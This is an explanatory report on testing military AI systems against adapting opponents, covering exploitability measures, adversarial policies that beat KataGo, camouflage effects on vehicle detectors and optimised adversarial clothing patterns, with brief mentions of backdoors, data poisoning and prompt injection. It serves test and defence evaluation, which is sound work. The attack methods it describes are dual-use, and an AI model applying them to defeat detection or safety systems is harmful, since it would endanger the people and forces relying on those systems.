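# Testing how an adversary could exploit military AI systems

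## What military tests measure and what an opponent changes

Armed forces test equipment before they issue it, which increasingly includes AI-enabled systems. These are weapons, vehicles, sensors and software tools in which a learned component affects what the system does. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most testing measures effectiveness, which is how well a system accomplishes its mission when its intended operators use it under realistic conditions. An effective system can still be highly exploitable. Exploitability is how much an opponent who adapts to the system can reduce its performance, given stated limits on the opponent's knowledge, access, time and money.

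In a small trial at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a system meant to detect people missed all eight Marines who tried to reach it undetected. DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to give infantry squads robotic scouts, and one task was to detect people approaching the squad. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes Marines in the California desert moving between open ground and mock city blocks while ground and air vehicles watched the area ahead and the flanks. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes the trial of one such detector, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* relays the story. For six days Marines walked around in front of the system to train it. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA challenged them to touch the robot without being detected. Two of the eight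 who tried somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

This anecdote concerns one prototype and rests on Root's recollection. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what the technology could do by 2023. The way the detector failed is still relevant, though. It had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed Marines who didn't look like people walking.

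### The kinds of military testing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, sorts the Pentagon's tests into three main kinds in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. Only the government carries out operational testing, which checks whether the system works in realistic conditions before full-rate production. Live-fire testing examines how well systems configured for combat survive attack and destroy targets. For a robotic scout, developmental testers might play recorded video to the detector in a laboratory, operational testers would send the robot on patrol with an ordinary squad, and live-fire testers would shoot at it to see how well it survives.

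These tests feed four judgements, which the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines:

- **Operational effectiveness** is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. The definition concerns the unit, so a fine sensor that confuses its operators can still fail.
- **Operational suitability** is how well the unit can put the system into the field and keep it there, given its reliability, maintenance, transport, safety and training needs.
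- **Survivability** is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. It covers how easily an enemy can find and engage them, how much damage a hit does and how fast they recover.
- **Lethality** is the degree to which a weapon can disrupt or destroy the functions that its target depends on.

This scheme does include an enemy. The same instruction calls for effectiveness in "contested" environments, where an enemy tries to detect, disrupt, deceive or destroy friendly capabilities, and it counts cyberattack and electromagnetic attack among the threats. The difficulty is deciding which enemy to test against. Testers can represent the threats that intelligence has described, but a fielded system will meet people who have watched it work and changed their behaviour in response.

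### Accuracy, precision and recall

A learned detector gives testers something to count. Take an invented test of 1,000 camera scenes, 100 of which contain a person.

| | Person present | No person present |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports a person** | 90 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| **Detector reports nothing** | 10 (false negatives) | 870 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 960 of 1,000, or 96 percent. Precision is the share of reports that are right, 90 of 120, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, 90 of 100, or 90 percent.

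A useless system can score high on accuracy when the thing it looks for is rare. A detector that never reported anyone would be 90 percent accurate on this test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate. Precision and recall avoid this problem because they ignore true negatives, though the guidebook warns that they can mislead where true negatives matter to the mission. Developers can also trade precision for recall. A detector set to report on weaker evidence finds more people but raises more false alarms, and the soldiers who will respond to those alarms should judge how many are tolerable.

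An opponent can lower either recall or precision. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, distinguishes hiding, which causes false negatives, from using decoys, which cause false positives. Suppose the people in the invented test hide so well that the detector finds 9 of them instead of 90. Recall drops to 9 percent, but accuracy falls only to 88 percent, and a commander who saw only the accuracy figure might not worry. Now suppose that nobody hides but decoys set off false reports in another 240 of the empty scenes. Recall stays at 90 percent, but precision falls to 25 percent, so whoever checks the alerts gets three false ones for every real one. Zhang and colleagues point out that large numbers of false alarms tie up the people who review them, at least until they start ignoring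 the system.

### What a held-out test set can show

Developers normally test a model on data kept out of both training and tuning, because the model may have been fitted to peculiarities of the examples it learned from. This held-out set is typically 10 to 30 percent of the data, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. A good score on it is real evidence that the model learned something that carries over to new examples of the same kind.

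The guidebook tells testers to verify that the training and test portions are statistically similar. This is sound advice for catching a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it also means that the same things will be missing from both portions. If six days of footage of walking Marines is split at random, the test set, like the training set, will contain no Marines doing somersaults.

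The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing for the US Air Force, notes, for example, that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions. Models also cannot reliably recognise inputs unlike their training data, so they may give wrong answers without warning. According to the study, held-out tests offer some defence because they can expose an attack that lowers overall performance. They are a poor defence against a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model performs well on every test scene without the trigger, and nobody can test all possible triggers.

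### Test conditions as a sample of the future

All these scores assume that the test conditions are a fair sample of future conditions, though testers rarely need to say so. When that assumption holds, a commander can use statistics to judge how far to trust a score. With 100 people in the test and a measured recall of 90 percent, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about six percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences between the test conditions and future ones.

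A test can predict how often a system will fail in use if the conditions that cause failure are about as common in use as in the test. This is mostly true of weather, which doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses. For example, if a detector fails in fog and fog covers a region on 5 percent of days, a test with the same share of foggy days will measure the weakness, and over a year the detector will be blind about 5 percent of the time. But an enemy who learns of the weakness can cause the same failure by laying smoke on the morning of an attack. The flaw is no larger than before, but the detector now fails whenever the enemy can arrange it, so the 5 percent figure no longer predicts how often it will fail.

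*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on moving civilian research into defence, warns that an adversary can probe for the input conditions that testing did not cover. Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, made the same point when he said "the adversary always gets a vote", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

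Test engineers use the word "drift" for performance that decays as the world changes. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversary responses among its causes, along with new missions and general changes in the world. Grouping these causes makes some sense, because monitoring may catch all of them and retraining may fix the damage. But an opponent looks for the conditions where the model performs worst and can switch to them overnight, while dirt on a lens or a changing landscape degrades the model gradually and without aim.

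### Tactical and virtual exploitation

Opponents can exploit a military AI system in two broad ways. Tactical exploitation defeats the system through what it senses or meets on the battlefield, using decoys, camouflage, unusual movement, jamming, or spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals). Virtual exploitation defeats it through its training data, model, software, networks or text inputs. The National Academies make a similar distinction. They rank cyber access to the data, model or software as the most likely risk, but warn that strong cyber defences still leave an enemy free to use camouflage, concealment and deception, as the Marines in the box did.

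The division is useful mainly because different people have to do the attacking, defending and testing, but the categories overlap. An army that disguises its vehicles while the other side is collecting images for retraining can corrupt the training data without breaking into a computer. The National Academies list physical deception as one way to poison data.

A red team tests a system by playing the adversary. Before it begins, it needs a threat model, which describes the assumed attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) of Sandia National Laboratories include the threat model and the rules of engagement in the first step of an assessment. They also want the assessors to be independent of the development team, so that an unwelcome finding does not damage anyone's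 career.

The Marines' threat model is easy to reconstruct. Their goal was to touch the robot, and they had seen how its developers trained it. They could enter its field of view but apparently had no access to its software, and they used a box and a tree to disguise themselves. People who didn't know that the detector had been trained on people walking might have walked up to it and been caught. Any red-team score, including the Marines' eight out of eight, is hard to interpret without knowing the attackers' goal, knowledge, access and resources.

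### The precedent of electronic warfare

Militaries were adapting to each other's technology long before AI. When a jammer drowns out a radar's echo, the radar's operators change frequency and the jammer's operators follow. Engineers call these moves countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. Zhang and colleagues use the Second World War contest over radio and radar as a reference point for fragile AI. They conclude that speed matters in recognising that the enemy has defeated a device, withdrawing it from the battlefield and issuing something new.

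A recent example is the Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell used by Ukraine that steers by satellite signals and has no learned component. A New York Times report in The Japan Times (2024) describes two confidential Ukrainian studies, which found that precision weapons performed well when they first arrived and became less effective as Russian forces adapted. One dataset covers nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and the Kyiv Post gives the hit rate in January as 55 percent. By the time Ukraine abandoned the shell, fewer than 10 percent were hitting their targets, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Defence Blog. These figures were leaked and came out while Kyiv was pressing the Pentagon for upgrades, so they warrant some caution, but the decline itself is hardly in doubt. Even an honest trial in January would have greatly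 overestimated the shell's accuracy in August.

*Iskander*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, finds that Ukrainian air defences did worse by 2025 against improved Russian ballistic missiles, even at sites known to have Patriot launchers. The data are patchy, with defenders intercepting virtually every Iskander in some months and none in others.

### What a learned component adds

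Anyone who knew that Excalibur steered by satellite could predict that jamming would hurt it. A learned component's weaknesses can't be predicted from its design in this way, because nobody wrote its logic down. The Department of Defense's guidebook explains that developers instead have a model learn a procedure from a large number of examples, correcting it when its outputs are wrong. The learned procedure is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation. No engineer at DARPA wrote a rule that people walk upright, so no reviewer could have found that rule and objected to it. By contrast, the guidebook treats AI that runs on hand-written rules as "just software", with nothing special to test.

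Another difference is dependence on data. Smith and colleagues describe the mismatch between training data and the place of deployment as a key limitation of machine learning. This mismatch causes problems even without an enemy, and an enemy can also attack the data. Someone who slips examples into a public dataset that a military developer later uses gains some influence over a system they may never see, and the National Academies note that such tampering can be difficult to detect.

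Two copies of a model have identical parameters and will normally make the same mistake on the same input, so a trick that beats one robot has a good chance of beating every robot running that version. A ruse that fools one human sentry may fail on the next, because sentries differ in eyesight, experience and suspicion. Weapons had shared flaws before AI, since every Excalibur shell relied on the same satellites. Learned components extend the problem to work such as keeping watch, which armies used to spread across many different people.

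Uniformity also helps the owner. Zhang and colleagues argue that once someone has spotted an attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that specific example. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing it as a software update takes only hours, compared with weeks to retrain personnel. But a detector that misses an intruder raises no alarm, so noticing the attack depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people spot-check the system's output. They cannot estimate how long that takes.

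## Why a high score can hide a weak system

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can measure exploitability. It compares a system's average score under fixed conditions with its score against the most damaging response the opponent has the resources to make.

### Average score, best reply and exploitability

Let u(s, e) be the score of a system s in a condition e, such as the share of enemy vehicles that a recogniser finds in fog. If p(e) is the share of the test that takes place in condition e, the average score M is:

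M(s) = Σ p(e) × u(s, e)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the conditions. Suppose a recogniser finds 90 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and a fifth of the test takes place in fog. Then M is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84 percent. The testers set the shares of clear weather and fog in advance.

An opponent chooses the condition after studying the system. Let k be the opponent's budget of knowledge, access, time and money. The score against the opponent's best reply, W, is:

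W(s, k) = the minimum of u(s, a) over every action a that k allows

Exploitability, X, is the gap between the two scores:

X(s, k) = M(s) − W(s, k)

Exploitability can't fall as an adversary's resources grow, because an adversary with more resources can still do whatever one with fewer could. Any attack that works sets a minimum for exploitability, since the best possible attack must be at least as damaging. If testers find no attack, exploitability could still be high, because they may have missed one.

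A system can have low exploitability and still perform badly. A recogniser that found half of all vehicles whatever the enemy did would have an exploitability of zero, but a commander would be better off with one that dropped from 95 percent to 60 under attack. Buyers therefore need to know a system's worst-case performance as well as how far an enemy can reduce it from normal.

Game theorists usually measure the gap by subtracting W from the score that a perfect player could guarantee against any opponent, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does. Nobody knows that score for a battlefield, so the formula above uses the average test score instead.

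### A choice between two recognisers

Take two invented recognisers and a cheap countermeasure, such as a cover that breaks up a vehicle's outline.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles found | 95% | 88% |
| Vehicles with the countermeasure found | 40% | 75% |
| Exploitability, if all test vehicles are plain | 55 points | 13 points |

If a share q of the vehicles carries the countermeasure, A finds 0.95 − 0.55q of all the vehicles and B finds 0.88 − 0.13q. The two are equal when 0.42q = 0.07, so B is better once q exceeds one in six. Testers who fitted the countermeasure to one vehicle in ten would see A find 89.5 percent of the vehicles and B find 86.7 percent, and they might well recommend A. That recommendation would be right if the enemy's fleet had the same mix.

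But the enemy chooses the mix. Let v be the value to the enemy of one vehicle escaping detection. Against A, the countermeasure raises a vehicle's chance of escape from 5 percent to 60 percent, so the enemy gains by using it if it costs less than 0.55v. Against B, it raises the chance from 12 percent to 25 percent, so the enemy gains only if it costs less than 0.13v.

| Cost of the countermeasure | A finds | B finds |
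|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13v | 40% (enemy uses it) | 75% (enemy uses it) |
| Between 0.13v and 0.55v | 40% (enemy uses it) | 88% (enemy doesn't bother) |
| Above 0.55v | 95% (enemy doesn't bother) | 88% (enemy doesn't bother) |

A is the better choice only if the countermeasure is expensive. B's advantage is largest in the middle band, at 48 points, because B resists the countermeasure well enough that the enemy would waste money on it. The one-in-six threshold no longer affects the calculation, since an enemy with identical vehicles and plenty of covers will cover every vehicle or none.

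If the enemy has only enough covers for a tenth of its fleet, A again finds more vehicles overall. But the enemy would presumably cover the vehicles it most wanted to hide, such as missile launchers, and A would find only 40 percent of those.

### Searching for the best reply

When the enemy has one known countermeasure, finding its best reply takes a few lines of arithmetic. But most contests have far too many possible actions to check. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in one form of two-player poker at about 10^160, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

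One way to estimate a player's exploitability is to freeze the player and train an opponent against it. Because the player's behaviour is fixed, the opponent can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. The trained opponent may fall short of the best possible reply, so its winnings give only a minimum for exploitability.

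In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, one learned player lost 0.72 points a game to a strong general-purpose opponent. An opponent trained specifically against it won about three times as much from it. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and the learned player was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random. Timbers and colleagues conclude that head-to-head results alone can mislead.

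Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, had already used this approach on simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play, practicing against opponents that were learning alongside it. The researchers then stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as many training steps as the runner had needed. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker.

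The blocker won because seeing it confused the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time. The confusion came from poses that training had selected for that effect, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 percent of the time. The Marines in the cardboard box, by contrast, could beat their detector just by looking unfamiliar.

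The method did not always work. In simulated sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses, the trained adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse against two other victims than ordinary opponents did.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so a more capable system might not have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo plays far better than any human.

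The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but not the parameters. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and then faced copies that searched further ahead. Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

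The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, the adversary lost every game.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.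 Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An operator watching that figure would have had almost no warning. The adversary was also a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, so a ranking by general strength would put it far below KataGo and give no hint that it could win.

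A person could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. The adversary transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but people using the ring attack have since beaten both.

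Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either flaw. A military system could have a similarly long and successful record against opponents who weren't looking for its weaknesses.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 percent more training, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

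Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to close the gap. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each, with the following results at 65,536 visits:

- **Practice on ring positions.** By May 2024, KataGo had trained on many more of these positions, some from earlier versions of the attack. A new attacker still won 56 percent of games with a larger ring.
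- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker won 42 percent of games after using 26 percent as much computing as the defender.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's image-style network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. An attacker adapted to it won 78 percent of games.

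The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, gives a similar result for KataGo's December 2023 version, where an attacker's win rate fell from 65 percent to 27 percent as KataGo's search increased sixteenfold. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but they could always find a new one that worked, at least when the defender searched less. A tester who replays last year's attacks will therefore mostly confirm that the developers have fixed them.

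Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a fighting game. Training against a varied league of opponents made the AI players harder to exploit, yet a specially trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time. Humans could also win fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

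How much self-play helps seems to depend on the game. In *GARIP* (2026), a study of self-play methods, newly trained exploiters won 52 percent of games against an early version of a player in a tiny piece-dropping game, but 28 percent after the player had trained longer. In Connect Four, the figure stayed at 79 percent.

The most encouraging result comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The defender's resistance rose fairly steadily on tests kept out of training. This is good evidence that such training can generalise, but those tests are less demanding than training a new attacker against the finished model, which is how researchers defeated the Go defences.

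### Evidence from simulated combat

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, learned agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other, and the winner then fought a human pilot, as the organisers recount in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The winner, built by Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). That score is almost as impressive as KataGo's, but five fights gave the pilot little chance to search for odd manoeuvres that might confuse the program.

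Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, selected its agents by their performance under fixed conditions, so it was maximising M in the notation above. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a benchmark of five opponents, with 25 matches against each from set starting positions. Selecting agents this way made sense for the competition, because the organisers first scored every entry against scripted opponents.

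Later research has mostly used the same kind of measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies by task, algorithm, simulator, use of radar and other features, but has no column for exploitability. It also finds that many of the studies pit identical aircraft against each other and simplify the sensors. A real enemy would look for an uneven fight and try to interfere with the sensors.

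Some researchers do vary the conditions. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained a policy, the rule an agent learns for choosing its actions, on the F-16 alone. They then had it fly four other aircraft, and it won 45.5 percent of fights on average. This tests whether the policy can cope with a new aircraft, but not whether it can cope with an enemy who has studied it. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, warns that policies trained against scripted opponents often overfit to a narrow range of behaviour. To avoid such overfitting, *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making* (2025) trains dogfighting policies against a deliberately varied population of opponents and reports much greater robustness.

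*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) comes closer to measuring exploitability, though it tested a simulated car and walking robot rather than weapons. Attackers and defenders revised their methods over eight generations. New attacks defeated old defences, and new defences restored some of the lost protection. By the fifth generation, the attackers had begun to target the defences themselves. Some failures persisted to the end. The study included only one run on each platform, so it can't show how often a contest would go this way.

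Most of the evidence that military agents are exploitable comes from games and simulated robots. It is strong enough to justify looking for the weakness in a combat system, but it can't be used to predict how large the weakness will be.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Planning for the worst case can lead to bad choices. With an unlimited budget, an opponent could beat almost any system, so W would no longer separate good systems from bad ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both are as exploitable as possible, even though the first is clearly better. Guarding against attacks that never come also reduces performance. In the invented example, choosing B means missing seven more vehicles in every hundred if the countermeasure never appears.

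Real enemies have limited knowledge and time. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo as often as they liked, and training the ring attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single high-end graphics processor. An enemy may have no copy of a classified recogniser and few chances to experiment on it. A later section covers the evidence on what attackers can do.

These are good reasons to limit the opponent's budget, but they don't justify going back to the average score, which assumes that the opponent won't adapt. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that militaries would almost certainly be wrong to assume that the effort involved will make attacks rare, because their opponents have the time and ability to prepare them and often control the ground on which the machines operate.

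One way to set the limit is to measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed. This measure separates the two chess programs, because an opponent needs no training to beat the one that resigns. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness by the computing needed to train a winning adversary. They add a human standard, that a program should not make game-losing blunders a person would avoid, and KataGo failed both tests.

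A planner who is unsure whether the enemy will adapt can also weigh the two possibilities by how likely each is. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a poker technique from 2007, the restricted Nash response, which prepares a player for an opponent who follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays freely. If the enemy will fit the countermeasure to either all of its vehicles or none, B has the better expected score when the chance of adaptation is more than one in six. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that q is now a belief about the enemy instead of a share of its fleet.

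The enemy also does not have to find the perfect reply. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents, scores each agent from 0 to 1 by the share of the best possible gain it achieves. An enemy who scored 0.5 would cut A's detection rate from 95 percent to 67.5 percent. B would still detect 75 percent against an enemy who scored 1.

The hard part is setting a realistic limit on the attacker's resources. Finding the ring attack took years of processor time, but Pelrine could then use it without a computer. A red team that considered only the resources of a lone Go player would have ruled the attack out. For a military system, the limit should account for everyone who might search for weaknesses and share them with the enemy's troops, over the whole period in which the system stays unchanged. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and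 then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. This keeps the test results valid, but it also gives an opponent an unchanging system to study.

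## Tactical exploitation through decoys, camouflage, movement and sensor interference

Many methods of tactical exploitation, such as putting out dummy tanks or covering a vehicle with branches, are older than computers and also work on people. Evidence that an army used one of these methods, or that it fooled somebody, therefore does not show that it fooled an AI.

### From scene to action

A drone searching a road for trucks can strike one only if four conditions hold, and an opponent can interfere with each. The scene must contain a truck that looks roughly as the drone's developers expected. The sensor, usually a camera, must record it. The recogniser, normally the learned component, must identify the truck in the recording. The drone or its operator must then act on the identification in time.

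| Tactic | Where it enters | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Scene | The recogniser reports targets that aren't there |
| Concealment | Scene | The recogniser misses a target or gives it the wrong name |
| Unusual behaviour | Scene | The recogniser meets something absent from its training data |
| Jamming | Sensor | Noise drowns out the real signal |
| Spoofing | Sensor | The sensor records a false signal as real |
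| Saturation | Recogniser and action | More objects arrive than the system can process or shoot at |

A mistake at one stage may not carry through to the next. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces the steps between an attack and a crash. In one case, an attacker interferes with a vehicle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so that it misses an obstacle. This causes a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors and the attacker can keep up the interference. Another attack slows the lidar's detection, which can cause a crash even if the result is correct.

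### Behaviour missing from the training data

The Marines got past DARPA's detector because it had learned only from people walking. Scharre calls this kind of mismatch between training and use "distributional shift." Phil Root told him that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a walking person looks different from a standing one. Unusual movement is therefore likely to help infantry evade detection more than it helps tank crews.

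The trial was too small to show how well such tricks work. Even if each Marine counts as a separate attempt, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 percent, and the two Marines under the box made only one attempt together. The account in Task & Purpose also gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally, so readers can't tell from it how much the tricks helped.

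### Ordinary camouflage

Better measurements exist for vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested how camouflage affects a detector trained without it. The team, based mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles of seven of those types. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on both naming vehicles correctly and locating them accurately.

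The researchers also tried to restore the detector's performance by using an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, then retraining the detector on a mix of edited and original ones.

| Test photographs | Trained on plain vehicles | Retrained with artificial camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
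| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart once branches or nets covered their distinguishing features. Such mistakes could matter as much in combat as missing a vehicle altogether. The seven types included the Russian T-90 tank and the American M1A2, and a force that confuses them may fire on its own side.

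Camouflage had lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, and retraining recovered 13.1 of them without any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Some of this gain came just from training on partly hidden vehicles, since drawing black bars across the training pictures raised the score to 62.6. The editing model drew branches and nets convincingly but not multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures of this covering, the detector's score on vehicles with the covering rose to as much as 79.8, but its overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

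These results come from one detector and from photographs taken mostly close up at ground level. A drone's camera pointed down from a few hundred metres would capture far less of each vehicle, so the loss in detection performance could be quite different.

### Adversarial examples

Nets and branches hide a vehicle from both people and software, whereas an adversarial example exploits the model specifically. It is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. Using one against a trained model is a form of evasion, the general term for altering a trained model's input to cause an error.

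A simple model shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, w, and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, which lowers the score by:

ε × Σ |w|

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, with weights that average 0.001 in size. Changing each pixel's brightness by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1. That may be enough to turn a detection into a miss, although each pixel has barely changed. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave like a weighted sum when the changes are small. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change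 each pixel.

On a battlefield, the attacker usually can't edit the camera's image and has to change the object instead. The pattern must then work from many viewpoints. If x is the scene, δ the pattern, t a viewing condition such as a particular distance and angle, and f the model's confidence that a target is present, the attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest average confidence:

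minimise over δ: the average over t of f(t(x, δ))

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), the best-known early demonstration of a physical adversarial attack, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in all of their laboratory photographs and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. This showed that an adversarial pattern could still work when distance and angle changed. But the researchers had already cropped each image to the sign, so the classifier only had to name it, which is easier than finding a target in a whole landscape.

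Recent patterns look more like something a soldier might wear. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes patterns of angular patches in fixed camouflage colours. A computer rearranges the patches to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present. The researchers put these patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people and compared them with random arrangements of the same colours. In the best case, the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the optimised one. This comparison separates the effect of the arrangement from the effect of wearing camouflage at all.

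The researchers optimised the patterns against a single detector, but the patterns also lowered the scores of related detectors by 0.18 to 0.51, so an attacker might not need a copy of the exact model. However, all the detectors came from the YOLO family, and an unrelated design might be harder to fool. Coverage also mattered a great deal. When the researchers pasted a patch onto each person in ordinary photographs, optimising it lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.06.

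### Why a pattern can fail outdoors

The Fraunhofer researchers tested everything on a screen and left printing and physical trials for later. The effect may be weaker in physical use, since most of it disappeared when they kept an optimised arrangement but swapped its colours for another camouflage palette. Ink, cloth, mud, fading and evening light all change colours, and the wearer can control few of these factors.

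Distance is another problem for patterns worn on clothing, because a camera may not resolve them. If a camera records 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a soldier's half-metre-wide chest covers about 17 pixels at 100 metres. At 500 metres it covers three or four, too few to show a detailed pattern. The soldier may be hard to detect at that range anyway, but not because of the pattern. Cloth also folds as people move, distorting the pattern, and a pattern optimised for a view from the side may not work from above.

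A pattern's success rate on single images is a poor guide to whether it would hide a truck throughout a drone's approach, because the drone gets many chances to recognise its target. If the pattern hid the truck in 90 percent of video frames, and each frame were independent of the others, the truck would stay hidden through 20 frames in a row only 12 percent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be higher.

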